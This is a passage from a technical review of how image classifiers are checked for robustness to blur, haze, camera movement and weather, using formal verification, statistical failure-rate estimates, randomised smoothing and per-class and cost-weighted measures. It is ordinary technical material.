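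Their largest network was a ResNet-18 with 11.7 million parameters, which they checked on 50 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images. The table shows how many images had a proof covering every strength from zero to the limit.

| Kernel width | Strength up to | Box blur | Sharpening | Shake 0° | Shake 45° | Shake 90° | Shake 135° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.2 | 46 | 46 | 47 | 46 | 46 | 46 |
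| 3 | 1.0 | 32 | 46 | 42 | 40 | 42 | 35 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 22 | 43 | 30 | 26 | 34 | 23 |
| 9 | 0.2 | 46 | 46 | 45 | 46 | 46 | 45 |
| 9 | 1.0 | 10 | 40 | 19 | 17 | 17 | 21 |

(Box blur gives every pixel under the kernel the same weight. A width of 9 is more than a quarter of the width of these pictures.)

In all 120 settings, the verifier either proved robustness or found a counterexample for every image without timing out, so the robust accuracy of this network on these images is an exact count. With pixel boxes, by contrast, the verifier could generally prove nothing about much smaller convolutional networks. Brückner and Lomuscio found that kernel width and strength affected verifiability much more than network size did. Verification took roughly 75 to 300 seconds per image on a server with 28 processor cores, which is slow for a full test set but feasible for a sample of several hundred images.

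A proof for a wide blur kernel does not cover a narrower one. With box blur up to a strength of 0.6, the verifier proved 38 images for width 7 but only 35 for width 5, so at least three images were safe with the wider blur and unsafe with the narrower one. An engineer who does not know a camera's exact blur has to check several widths.

The direction of shake mattered most for handwritten digits. With full-strength shake and a kernel of width 9, 36 of 45 queries were proved at 90° but only 13 at 135°. The queries covered three networks with 2 to 6 layers of 256 ReLU units. If a camera's mounting vibrates mainly in one direction, an average over all angles would be a poor guide to how the model will perform.

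Brückner and Lomuscio also re-implemented an earlier method by Mziou-Sallami and Adjed, which is meant to cover every possible blur of a given width at once. It lets each pixel vary independently between the darkest and brightest values nearby. On the same four groups of networks, it produced no proofs, even at width 3. Most queries ended in counterexamples, but many of these may not be actual blurs, because the pixels vary independently.

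### Camera movement

When a camera turns or shifts, each pixel shows a different part of the scene. A pixel near the edge of a sign may go from black to white to grey as the edge passes over it. Its value changes nonlinearly with the camera's angle, so neither of the substitutions above will work.

For a flat surface, a formula called a homography gives the exact relation between two camera views. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, use it to enclose the curve of each pixel between straight lines:

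1. For a given pixel and camera movement, the homography gives the matching point in the original picture. Interpolating between the neighbouring pixels there gives the new value.
2. The program samples this value at several movements within the allowed range and fits line segments just below and just above the samples.
3. The curve may still cross a segment between two samples. The program therefore calculates the fastest possible change of the curve, which limits how far it can stray, and shifts the segment by that amount.
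4. The verifier, again Venus, receives the shifted segments as limits on every pixel.

Step 3 provides the guarantee. Suppose the gap between a segment and the curve is 0.2 at one sample and 0.3 at another sample one degree away, and cannot change by more than 0.4 per degree. Between the samples, the gap cannot exceed (0.2 + 0.3)/2 + 0.4/2 = 0.45. If that limit is too loose, the program takes another sample halfway between them and repeats the calculation.

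Durand and colleagues applied this to 100 images from each of three test sets, using networks from the verification competition. The competition's traffic-sign networks have 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters. The table shows the percentage of images with a proof.

| Camera movement | Range | Digits | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roll (tilting sideways) | 0 to 5° | 61 | 69 | 0 |
| Pitch (nodding) | 0 to 5° | 5 | 10 | 0 |
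| Yaw (turning left or right) | 0 to 5° | 25 | 7 | 0 |
| Forward | 0 to 1 m | 50 | 21 | 0 |
| Sideways | 0 to 1 m | 73 | 83 | 0 |
| Vertical | 0 to 1 m | 53 | 24 | 0 |

They then studied a classifier that decides whether a runway is visible, which informs the pilot's choice between landing and going around. They proved robustness to shifts of up to 10 cm for 16% of the test images, and to rotations of up to 1° for 1%. An aircraft on approach moves much more than 10 cm between two video frames, so proofs for such small shifts would have no practical use even if they covered every image.

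Durand and colleagues read these results as evidence that the networks are vulnerable to camera movement. They may be right, but a missing proof is weaker evidence here than it was for haze or blur, because the verifier lets each pixel vary independently between its limits and so also covers pictures that no camera movement would produce. In the benchmark runs, the calculation in step 3 also allowed an error of 0.01 in each limit. An error of that size could be enough by itself to block a proof, since Bosman and colleagues' fully connected traffic-sign network, with standard training, had an average proven level of only 0.007 for pixel changes. In addition, 178 of the traffic-sign queries timed out. The share of images that actually fail when the camera moves could be far below 100%, and ordinary tests at many angles would estimate it better.

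The same caution applies to larger movements. For digits, the share with a proof fell from 76% for yaw up to 1° to 25% for yaw up to 5° and zero for yaw up to 10°. Some of that fall presumably reflects lower robustness, but the limits also grow looser as the range widens. Durand and colleagues suggest splitting a large range into smaller ones, which should help separate the two effects.

The proofs that do exist depend on several assumptions about the camera and the scene:

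- The camera behaves like a pinhole, with any lens distortion known and corrected.
- For shifts in position, the scene is flat and nothing in front hides part of it. (A pure rotation needs neither condition.)
- The published formulas for shifts treat the picture as lying on the ground, which suits a runway or a road marking better than an upright sign.
- Parts of the scene that come into view have invented content, called padding.

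For CIFAR-10 with yaw up to 2.5°, the share of proofs was 34% with black padding and 42% with padding that mirrored the picture at its edge. The choice of padding made no difference for traffic signs. If the classifier works on a crop from a larger photograph, an engineer could take the missing strip from that photograph instead of padding.

### Simulators that learn from data

Unlike haze, shake and camera movement, falling snow has no usable formula. For such conditions, *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (Wu, Tagomori and colleagues, 2022) replaces the formula with a second neural network. This generator takes a clean picture and a few control numbers, z, and returns a changed version of the picture. Different values of z might produce different amounts of snow. The researchers join the generator to the classifier and verify the two as one network, to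 check whether the label stays correct for every z within a distance δ of zero.

Wu and colleagues use generators that end in S-shaped functions such as the sigmoid, which squeeze any number into a fixed range. Most verifiers are designed for functions made of straight segments, so the method first encloses the S-curve between straight lines. If the verifier then finds a counterexample, the program checks it against the true curve. A point between the lines but off the curve is a false alarm, so the program tightens the lines around that point alone and tries again. Wu and colleagues applied the method to changes of size, brightness, contrast and blur in handwritten digits, and to brightness and fog in CIFAR-10. They report that classifiers trained with the expected change in mind had significantly higher certified robustness to it. A version with sheared (slanted) digits became one of the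 benchmarks in *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024).

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is only as good as the generator. They point out that a person can look at a counterexample and see whether the classifier or the generator is at fault. A proof, however, comes with no picture to inspect. A generator that has learned only thin fog will lead to many valid proofs, but none will apply to thick fog. Before trusting such a proof, an engineer should compare the images the generator produces at the edge of the allowed range with real photographs.

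The theory behind the generators has a similar gap. It shows that, after successful training, some setting of z will probably produce a picture close to the real changed one. But the robustness proof covers only the generated pictures, and a classifier can be right about a generated picture and wrong about the real one it resembles.

The level δ is also difficult to interpret. The generator scales it differently for each image, so the same δ may mean dense fog in one image and thin fog in another. A second generator would use a different scale. Two classifiers can still be compared fairly on the same images with the same generator, but a robustness distribution over δ would combine values that aren't comparable from one image to another.

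*Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses verification under simulated image changes to rank two networks that steer a vehicle from camera images. It compares ResNet-18 with the less well-known NvidiaNet under two levels and types of image change, and each check took less than a second. NvidiaNet violated one of the specifications and ResNet-18 violated none, so the paper concludes that ResNet-18 is the more robust design. A single violated specification is weak evidence for comparing two designs, though it could be reason enough to reject the particular network that failed it.

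### A wildfire detector

The most complete industrial case is an airborne system that looks for new fires in infrared images. Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues (2026) verified the network that makes the final decision, as part of *veriFIRE*, a joint project of the Hebrew University and the manufacturer Elbit Systems. The network has 92,481 parameters and takes two frames of 25 by 25 pixels, an earlier one without a fire and the current one. The system raises an alarm if the network's score exceeds a threshold. For the study, the researchers added artificial fire signals to 2,011 real background recordings.

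Their first requirement was that a stronger fire should never lower the score. They multiplied the fire signal by a factor between 1 and 2 and checked whether the score could fall below its starting value. The image again changes linearly with the factor, and α,β-CROWN settled each query within about five minutes. It proved the requirement for 1,134 of the backgrounds (56%) and found counterexamples for the other 877.

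On 44% of backgrounds, the detector becomes less confident as a fire grows, which its designers did not intend. These counterexamples are not necessarily missed fires, because the score may dip only slightly and stay well above the alarm threshold. Refaeli and colleagues use the failures to choose new training data.

The second requirement concerned blur. A distant fire is smaller than one pixel, so its appearance depends mainly on how the lens spreads its light over the surrounding 5 by 5 pixels, which differs slightly between sensors. The sensor manufacturer's simulation of this effect contains operations that verifiers cannot handle, so Refaeli and colleagues trained a network with 18,521 parameters to imitate the simulation. The network's four inputs are the fire's horizontal position within a pixel, its vertical position, the fire's brightness and the amount of blur. The verifier then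 had to show that the score stays above the alarm threshold for every combination of these inputs within their operating ranges.

| Requirement | Unknowns | Proofs | Counterexamples | Time-outs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger fire, no lower score | 1 | 1,134 | 877 | 0 |
| Detection under any expected blur | 4 | 548 | 212 | 1,251 |

(The description of the set-up gives 1,698 blur queries, but the published results add up to 2,011.)

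With four unknowns instead of one, and a second network in front, 62% of the blur queries still had no answer after four hours on a graphics card. Refaeli and colleagues give an average solving time of 2,188 seconds, but they count each time-out as zero. Counting each time-out as four hours raises the average to about 11,100 seconds, just over three hours. The whole experiment took roughly 6,200 hours of graphics-card time for a network less than a hundredth the size of the ResNet-18 above.

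The 212 counterexamples are probably the most useful result. The researchers had used conventional random testing to set the lowest fire brightness in the query at a level the detector handled satisfactorily. For at least a tenth of the backgrounds, the verifier still found a combination of position, blur and brightness within the allowed range at which the detector would miss the fire. This took only 44 seconds on average. An engineer with a limited budget could run the same queries with a time limit of a few minutes and find most of the failures, but without the proofs.

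The 548 proofs apply to a network's imitation of the blur, and so only indirectly to the sensor. Refaeli and colleagues consider the imitation's errors negligible because they were smaller than the sensor's own noise on separate validation data. That is reasonable, but the check covered only a finite sample of settings, and they plan to verify the blur network too. Until then, an engineer could let each of the 25 generated pixels vary by the largest error seen in validation. The proofs would then cover errors up to that size, but with 25 more unknowns in every query, even fewer would finish in time.

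## Statistical estimates of the failure rate in use

Most of the wildfire detector's blur queries still had no answer after four hours. An engineer can often learn something useful much sooner by asking how often failures occur, instead of whether any failure exists. A model is probabilistically robust for an image if

P(the model gives x′ a wrong label) ≤ θ,

where x′ is a changed image drawn at random from a stated distribution and θ is the failure rate that the engineer will accept.

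The estimated failure rate depends on the distribution. In the haze example of the previous section, the label was wrong at densities from 0.10 to 0.20 and above 0.40. If densities are spread evenly from 0 to 0.40, the failure rate is 25%. At a site where 99% of images have a density below 0.10 and the rest are spread evenly from 0.10 to 0.40, the failure rate is 0.33%. The critical ε is 0.10 in both cases.

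Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed the term "probabilistic robustness" for settings without an attacker. Their definition requires nearly all random pairs of similar inputs to have similar outputs. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *ε-weakened Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, stay closer to the definition above by limiting the share of wrongly labelled points around one image. They argue that the regions with no failures are too small to be useful, because a raindrop on the lens or a change of light often moves an image outside them. In both papers, ε is a failure probability rather than a perturbation level.

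### Thirty thousand samples for one in 10,000

Suppose a model labels n independent random samples and makes no mistake. If its failure rate is p, the probability of such a run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. To support a failure rate of at most one in 10,000, an engineer therefore needs about 30,000 samples without a failure, or about 47,000 in total if one fails.

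The formula does not depend on image size or network design, so the method works for models that no verifier can handle. But it needs independent samples. At 30 frames per second, 30,000 consecutive video frames cover less than 17 minutes of driving and show the same few signs repeatedly. The engineer also has to fix n in advance and use fresh samples after any retraining.

Samples that include some failures need a more careful test. Huang and colleagues give a pass mark for this test, but the printed formula uses p(1 − p) where it should use the standard deviation, which is the square root of that product. With 10,000 samples and a limit of 1%, a network that fails exactly 1% of the time would pass more than 40% of tests under the printed formula, instead of the intended 5%.

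### PROVERO

*Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) presents PROVERO, a tool that tests whether the failure rate around one image is at most θ. It needs only the model's labels. The user chooses θ, a tolerance η and an error probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the tool returns "yes" if the true rate is at most θ and "no" if it is above θ + η. If the rate is between these two levels, the tool may return either answer, so a "yes" only supports a rate of at most θ + η.

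Estimating the rate directly to this precision takes 12·ln(1/δ)/η² samples, or 55 million for η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01. PROVERO usually needs far fewer because it tries easier tests first:

1. Draw enough samples to tell a rate of 0 from a rate above θ. If the share of failures is below a cut-off between the two, stop with "yes".
2. Draw enough samples to tell a rate of θ + η from a rate near 1. If the share is above the cut-off, stop with "no".
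3. Otherwise, halve both intervals by moving their outer ends towards the threshold, and repeat. Narrower intervals usually take more samples.
4. When both intervals have shrunk to a width of η, run a last test between θ and θ + η.

The tool divides δ among all the tests it might run, which keeps the total risk of a wrong answer below δ. For a true rate of 0.3 and a threshold of 0.1, Baluta and colleagues report that it needs 4,246 samples instead of 55 million.

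PROVERO reached no decision in fewer than 5% of cases on 33 digit networks and 2% of cases on five ImageNet networks with 15 to 50 million hidden units. ERAN, a verifier that can return "unknown", timed out on all five ImageNet networks. On the digits, it was inconclusive for more than half of the images at pixel changes above 0.05. For VGG16, one of the ImageNet networks, PROVERO needed about 658,000 samples per image at the stricter setting, which takes over half an hour at the reported 0.003 seconds per sample.

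The ImageNet experiment shows that the method scales, but it barely tests the networks because the changes to the images were so small. Their Euclidean length was at most 14/255. Spread evenly over an image's roughly 150,000 pixel values, which range from 0 to 1, the largest change moves each value by about 0.00014, or one twenty-eighth of a brightness step.

In one setting for the digits, θ was 0.0001 and η was 0.001, so a "yes" supports a failure rate of at most 0.0011 with 99% confidence. PROVERO used an average of 80,424 samples per image. About 4,200 samples without a failure would support the same bound at the same confidence, but this simpler test is more likely to reject a good model. A model with an acceptable failure rate of 0.0001 would show at least one failure in 4,200 samples about a third of the time.

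Baluta and colleagues also suggest comparing networks by the largest pixel change at which the tool still returns "yes". This level had an average correlation of 0.86 with the smallest change at which a PGD attack succeeded, but they calculated each correlation over 25 images on a single network. The result shows that the measure can identify the images on which a network is fragile, but not whether it would rank two networks correctly.

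### Smoothed classifiers

Randomised smoothing uses random samples to obtain a guarantee for every change in a range, but the guarantee applies to a modified classifier. Li, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *TSS*, describe the original version. The base classifier labels many copies of the image, each with different random noise added, and the smoothed classifier returns the most frequent label. Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation s, the winning label has a probability of at least p_A, and every other label has a probability of at most p_B. Then no change with a Euclidean length below R can alter the smoothed label, where

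R = (s/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For s = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is 0.32. In a 32 by 32 colour image, this covers a shift of every value by about one and a half brightness steps, which is far too little for weather.

Li, Weber and colleagues therefore replace the noise with the change they want to certify, such as blur. If the amount of blur is measured as the square of its standard deviation in pixels, blurring a picture by a and then by b is the same as blurring it once by a + b. The smoothed classifier blurs each copy of the picture by a further random amount, drawn from an exponential distribution with mean m.

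If the photograph already has blur a, the total blur of each copy is a plus the random amount. When the random amounts follow an exponential distribution with mean m, these totals have the same distribution as the sharp photograph's random blurs that exceed a, which make up a share e^(−a/m) of all its random blurs. So if the base classifier mislabels a share w of the sharp photograph's copies, it can mislabel at most w·e^(a/m) of the blurred photograph's copies. The most frequent label is still correct as long as this limit is below one half. With m = 10 and w = 1%, the limit is 37% at a = 36, which is a standard deviation of 6 pixels, so the certificate covers every blur up to that size.

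The same argument would apply to DeepCert's haze. Two layers of haze of the same colour leave (1 − ε₁)·(1 − ε₂) of the contrast, so −ln(1 − ε) adds up as a does. Drawing that quantity from an exponential distribution with mean 0.25, again with w = 1%, would certify all densities up to about 0.62.

Rotation is harder because it requires interpolating between pixels, and two turns of 15° do not give exactly the same image as one turn of 30°. Li, Weber and colleagues therefore use pixel noise again. They rotate the image to many angles (556 on CIFAR-10) and calculate how far the image at any angle in between can be from the nearest sampled image. The certificate holds if R is larger than that distance at every sampled angle.

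The table gives results for 500 ImageNet images. The last two columns show accuracy under the stronger of two attacks that search for a harmful setting of the change.

| Change | Certified, smoothed model | Attacked, smoothed model | Attacked, ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur up to 6 pixels | 51.6% | 52.6% | 8.2% |
| Brightness ±40% | 70.0% | 70.4% | 18.4% |
| Brightness and contrast ±40% | 61.4% | 68.4% | 0.0% |
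| Rotation ±30° | 30.4% | 37.8% | 37.0% |
| Blur, shift, brightness and contrast together | 32.8% | 47.4% | 4.0% |

The last row covers blur up to about 3 pixels, shifts up to 10 pixels and changes of 20% in brightness and contrast, in any combination.

The ordinary model was trained only on clean pictures, while the base classifiers were trained on changed ones, so the higher accuracy is not due to smoothing alone. For rotation, accuracy barely improved.

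The program estimates the label probabilities from a sample (100,000 copies per image for blur), so each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier, so to keep the guarantee, the finished system has to run that version rather than the base classifier alone. This means labelling many copies of every camera image, which may be too slow for a vehicle.

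In *General Lipschitz*, Korzh, Pautov and colleagues (2024) raised the certified share for brightness combined with shifts from 2% under the earlier method to 46%. Their bound is somewhat less rigorous because part of it comes from a numerical approximation. They certified only 9% for contrast combined with shifts, and explain that so much random change often leaves the correct label with less than half of the votes.

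### The robustness margin

PROVERO and smoothing both examine one image at a time. *Robustness Margin* (Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure for comparing whole networks. The user chooses the share of images that may fail, and the robustness margin is the largest ε at which no more than that share fails. For a share of 5%, the margin is the 5% point of the robustness distribution. The probability applies only to which image is drawn, and each image's critical ε still covers every allowed change.

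Kielhöfer and colleagues get a confidence interval by sorting the critical ε values and using the binomial distribution to pick two of them as its endpoints. With 100 images and a share of 5%, the 95% interval runs from the second-lowest value to the eleventh-lowest. They also offer a narrower interval, for which they assume a log-normal distribution.

In tests on three digit-classification networks, the first method needed at least 200 images to identify the more robust of two networks reliably, and the second needed about 100. The second method can use fewer images only because it assumes a log-normal shape, for which the evidence is weak, as described earlier. With too few images, both methods tended to give overlapping intervals rather than identify the wrong network as more robust.

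At an allowed failure rate of 5%, mnist-net and relu_4_1024 were equally robust, but Kielhöfer and colleagues warn that a different rate could change the order. They also exclude digits that a network misreads before any pixel is changed. If these counted as failures, relu_4_1024 would exceed the 5% limit on unaltered images, since its clean accuracy is 94.1%, and mnist-net would be clearly ahead.

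### Weighting failures by how often conditions occur

None of these measures takes account of how often each kind of input occurs in use. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, combine failure rates with an operational profile. They divide the space of possible inputs into cells, estimate the failure rate in each and weight it by the probability that an input falls there:

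misclassification probability per input = sum over all cells of (probability of the cell × failure rate in the cell)

Their cells are tiny regions of the input space, but three broad conditions are enough to show the calculation:

| Cell | Probability | Failure rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| Thin haze | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.0009 |
| Dense fog | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.0020 |
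| Total | 1.00 | | 0.0038 |

The model makes 38 errors per 10,000 inputs, and more than half of them occur in the 1% of inputs with dense fog.

The method also carries uncertainty through to the result. Suppose the probability of fog is known only to within a standard error of 0.005, and the failure rate in fog, from 100 samples, to within 0.04. If everything else is exact, the variance of the total is

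0.20²·0.005² + 0.01²·0.04² + 0.005²·0.04² = 0.0000012

The standard error is the square root of the variance, 0.0011, and the 97.5% upper bound is 0.0038 + 1.96 × 0.0011, or about 0.0059. Over 80% of the variance comes from uncertainty about how often fog occurs. Better weather records would therefore improve this estimate more than further pictures of fog.

Zhao and colleagues build their cells from the data:

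1. Find the smallest distance between two data points with different correct labels, and make the cells smaller than that, so that each should have a single correct label.
2. Estimate the probability of each cell by smoothing the collected data into a continuous distribution.
3. Take the cell's correct label from the data points inside it. If there are none, use the label that the model itself gives most often there. If the points disagree, count the whole cell as failing.
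4. Draw random inputs from the cell and count the errors.

The method was tested on three sets of points in a square and on two image datasets. Every cell could be examined only in the point sets.

| Data | Cells examined | Error on test data | Estimated misclassification probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points from a Siemens challenge | 62,500 | 1.80% | 0.49% |
| Sparse synthetic points | 62,500 | 8.00% | 0.83% |
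| Dense synthetic points | 250,000 | 0.79% | 0.52% |
| Handwritten digits | 170,000 | 2.35% | 3.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | 23,000 | 8.53% | 23.4% |

Zhao and colleagues take the low estimates for the points as a sign that those models are robust. But the method assumes that the data follow the operational profile. If the test points do too, the test error is already an unbiased estimate of the same probability, and a tenfold gap between the two estimates is hard to explain unless there were very few test points. The rule for empty cells may be the cause. In a cell without data, the rule treats the model's own label as correct, so a model that is consistently wrong there gets a failure rate of zero. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the rule breaks down in such regions. The higher figure is the one to use in a safety case.

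The published upper bounds also need checking. For the Siemens points, the paper gives a variance of 0.000004 and a 97.5% upper bound of 0.4899%, barely above the estimate. That bound is correct only if 0.000004 is the standard error. If it is the variance, the bound is 0.88%.

Several other assumptions are doubtful in practice. Training collections usually contain similar numbers of each class, so they do not follow an operational profile. The method treats the estimated cell probabilities as independent, although they must add up to one. It also assumes that inputs are spread evenly within each cell, whereas light and weather vary in more structured ways.

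The biggest obstacle is the number of cells, which grows exponentially with the number of pixel values. For the image collections, Zhao and colleagues therefore trained a second network to compress each picture to 8 or 16 numbers, divided that smaller space into cells and examined only the most probable ones. At the reported 6.74 seconds per cell, CIFAR-10 took about 43 hours. They do not report an upper bound for these results or the share of the profile that the examined cells cover. They suggest a cautious rule, which is to count every unexamined cell as failing. Even if the examined cells covered 99% of the profile, this would add one percentage point to the estimate and rule out any claim of a failure rate near one in 10,000.

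### Proofs for likely inputs only

An operational profile can also determine which inputs a verifier checks. In *VeriFlow*, Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner (2026) train a flow model, an invertible network that turns random numbers into inputs like those in its training data. They build it so that the most likely inputs correspond to numbers close to zero. The most likely 99% of inputs, for example, correspond to a region of numbers that a few linear inequalities describe. Because the flow is also piecewise linear, a verifier can treat the flow and the classifier as one network and check every input in the region.

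Abu Zaid and colleagues guarantee nothing outside the region their proof covers. If that region holds a share q of the learned distribution, the failure rate under that distribution is at most 1 − q, so showing a failure rate of at most one in 10,000 means proving correctness for the most likely 99.99% of inputs. Proving that labels are correct also requires a rule for what the correct label is, which could come from training a separate flow for each class.

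The learned distribution may not match the real one. To check this, Abu Zaid and colleagues run real inputs backwards through the flow and compare their distances from zero with the distances the model predicts. If the two cumulative curves differ by at most D, the share of real inputs outside the region is at most 1 − q + D. With a mismatch of 0.01, the method could not support a claimed failure rate below about 1%.

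Size is also a problem here, because a flow is invertible and so needs as many random numbers as the image has pixel values. For a small colour image, the verifier must still handle 3,072 unknowns, over a much larger region than the pixel boxes it already failed to verify for convolutional networks.

### Failures that a low average hides

One objection to failure rates, raised by Baluta and colleagues, is that an attacker looks for the weakest point, however rare it is. For example, in a linear classifier where all 3,072 pixel values have equal influence on the margin, moving every value by some amount ε in the worst direction may be just enough to change the label. If every value instead changes at random by up to ten times that amount, the changes largely cancel out, and the margin varies with a standard deviation of only about a tenth of its size. A wrong label would then take a change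 of 9.6 standard deviations, which happens less than once in 10²¹ draws. Real networks are not linear, but random sampling can miss their weak points for the same reason.

Baluta and colleagues reply that the failure rate is the right quantity for choosing a base classifier for smoothing, because the smoothed label depends on how many noisy copies are misclassified, not on how close the nearest failure is. That is true, but it does not help someone who uses an ordinary classifier without smoothing. If an attacker can alter the images, a low failure rate under random changes does not show that the classifier is safe, and the engineer needs proofs, smoothing certificates or at least tests with strong attacks.

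Weather can cause the same failure repeatedly, even though no one chooses it to make the model fail. Suppose the evening sun shines straight into the camera at one junction, the model always misreads the sign there, and such images make up one in 20,000 inputs. They add only 0.00005 to the failure rate, half of an allowed rate of one in 10,000, and a test with 30,000 random images would contain none of them 22% of the time. Yet the model misreads the sign for every vehicle that passes at that hour, and taking more frames does not help because the sun is in all of them.

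If the overall failure rate is at most B and a situation makes up a share s of the inputs, the failure rate in that situation can be as high as B/s. For example, if dense fog affects 1% of inputs, an overall rate of at most one in 10,000 limits the failure rate in dense fog to 1%, but it sets no limit for situations that occur in fewer than one in 10,000 inputs.

The remedy is to sample each important situation separately. Supporting a failure rate of one in 1,000 in each of 50 situations takes 3,000 samples per situation, or 150,000 in total. For 95% confidence in all 50 claims at once, each claim needs 99.9% confidence, which raises the total to about 345,000 samples. Simulation can supply that many images with haze or blur, but an engineer has to know that a situation such as low sun at a particular junction exists before simulating it.

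## Differences between classes

Average accuracy can hide poor performance on one class, just as it can hide poor performance in rare situations. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, trained smoothed classifiers to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones. One with 83.1% accuracy recognised 0.8% of the malignant lesions, while another with 83.2% accuracy recognised 41.3%. Most lesions in the dataset are benign, so accuracy is a poor measure of how well a classifier recognises malignant ones.

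The share of a class's images that a model labels correctly is its recall for that class. In their study of class differences, Bosman and colleagues extend this to robust recall:

robust recall up to ε = (number of images of the class with a correct clean label and a critical ε of at least ε) ÷ (number of all images of the class).

Robust accuracy is the average of the classes' robust recalls, weighted by each class's share of the dataset. Of the 4,110 images in the speed-sign test set, 450 show the 120 km/h sign. A model that failed on all 450 and on nothing else would still have a robust accuracy of 89%. With 1,000 equally common classes, failing on every image of one class would lower robust accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points.

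### Speed signs in haze

Paterson and colleagues also plotted DeepCert's haze results for each class of speed sign. Each test used a single haze level, so the results show recall at that level, not proven robust recall. Models 3A and 3B have nearly equal clean accuracy, but the 30 km/h sign is more robust to haze in 3B and the 70 km/h sign is more robust in 3A.

Unlike 3A, model 3B also mislabels some 70 km/h signs in very thin haze. These images barely affect the average threshold, but they matter more than that average because thin haze is common. Paterson and colleagues suggest looking for a feature the images share, then retraining with more examples of it or guarding against it in the running system.

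Haze barely lowers either model's score on the 50 km/h sign, but the high score reflects a default answer, since both models also label a solid haze-coloured rectangle as 50 km/h.

An engineer can detect a default answer from precision, but not from recall alone. Precision is the share of images given a label that belong to that class. At ε = 1, recall for 50 km/h is 100% but precision is only 18%. Plotting both against ε shows where the model starts giving the default answer regardless of the sign. A simpler check is to give the model solid rectangles in several haze colours, since the default may change with the colour. The default is also a hazard, because a vehicle in a 30 km/h zone would get a reading of 50 in thick fog.

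Class differences also appeared under blur. On CIFAR-10, model 6A recognised fewer blurred cats than model 6B until the blur level passed 0.7.

### Differences between digits and between networks

Bosman and colleagues again used k-binary search to compare classes in three of the digit networks described earlier, with 100 training and 100 test images of each digit. About 2% of cases involved a time-out or a memory error.

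In the paper's published results for test images, 107 of the 135 pairs of digits (45 in each network) differ at the 5% level, whereas chance alone would produce about seven. The paper's description of the classes within each network as significantly different is therefore supported for most pairs but not all.

Differences between networks are even more consistent. For every digit, all three networks have significantly different robustness distributions on test images. Bosman and colleagues point out that one network can be more robust than another for one class and less robust for another, so a ranking by overall robustness may not hold for the class that matters most.

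These distributions again leave out misread digits, which hides part of the problem. The network relu_4_1024 labels only 83 of the 100 test eights correctly, so its robust recall for eights in this sample cannot exceed 83% at any ε. For mnist-net the limit is 96%. (The published test accuracy of mnist-net, 99.6%, does not fit its recalls for the ten digits, which average 97.8%. It matches the training accuracy and is probably a slip. The lower figure still leaves mnist-net ahead of relu_4_1024 on clean digits.)

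### Which wrong label

So far, any wrong label has counted as a failure. Bosman and colleagues call this one-to-any verification. In one-to-one verification, the verifier looks for a change that produces one particular wrong label, called the target class.

Suppose an image of a 9 can first be misclassified as a 4 at a pixel change of 0.03, as a 7 at 0.05 and as a 6 at 0.30, and every other label takes more than 0.30. The one-to-any critical ε is just below 0.03, the smallest change that can produce a wrong label. If only a 6 would do harm, the image is safe at any change below 0.30. This detail takes more computation, because covering all nine targets requires nine searches per image.

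Bosman and colleagues therefore limited this part of the study to the digit 9. They chose it because *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (Zhang and Evans, 2018) had found that its errors vary most between target digits. That paper tested a network trained for provable robustness, with pixel changes of up to 0.2. For 10% of the nines, the proof method could not rule out misclassification as a 4, compared with 0.26% of the ones for misclassification as a 9. Pairs of digits that look alike were generally the vulnerable ones.

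The one-to-one results for the three networks also depend strongly on the target. On test images, 92 of the 108 pairs of targets have significantly different distributions. Results for the same target can also differ between networks. With 6 as the target, mnist-net's critical values spread over a much wider range than relu_4_1024's and seem to form three clusters, which Bosman and colleagues cannot yet explain. These results concern only one digit, so they show that targets can differ but not by how much for traffic signs.

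### What an error costs

Accuracy counts all misclassifications equally, even when their consequences differ. If a driver-assistance system reads a 30 km/h sign as 120, it may encourage the driver to go 90 km/h too fast past a school. If it reads a 120 sign as 100, the driver loses a little time.

A cost matrix gives each combination of true class and wrong label its own cost. The costs below are invented, in units of the mildest error:

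| True sign | Read as 30 | Read as 100 | Read as 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 0 | 80 | 100 |
| 100 km/h | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 120 km/h | 10 | 1 | 0 |

The expected cost per sign is the sum, over all combinations, of the probability of the true class × the probability of that label for the class × the cost. Suppose two models each read 1,000 signs of each kind:

| Result | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
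| 30 read as 120 | 10 | 1 |
| 120 read as 100 | 20 | 59 |
| All errors | 30 | 60 |
| Total cost | 1,020 | 159 |
| Cost per sign | 0.34 | 0.05 |

Model P makes half as many errors as model Q but costs more than six times as much.

Choosing a model rarely requires agreement on whether the worst error is exactly 100 times as bad as the mildest. Model P makes nine more severe errors than model Q, and Q makes 39 more mild errors than P, so Q is the better choice whenever a severe error is more than 39/9, or about 4.3, times as bad as a mild one.

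The choice of classifier also depends on the operational profile. With the costs in the table, P has the lower cost only where 120 km/h signs outnumber 30 km/h signs by more than 23 to one, as they might on a motorway.

### Proofs against the costly errors

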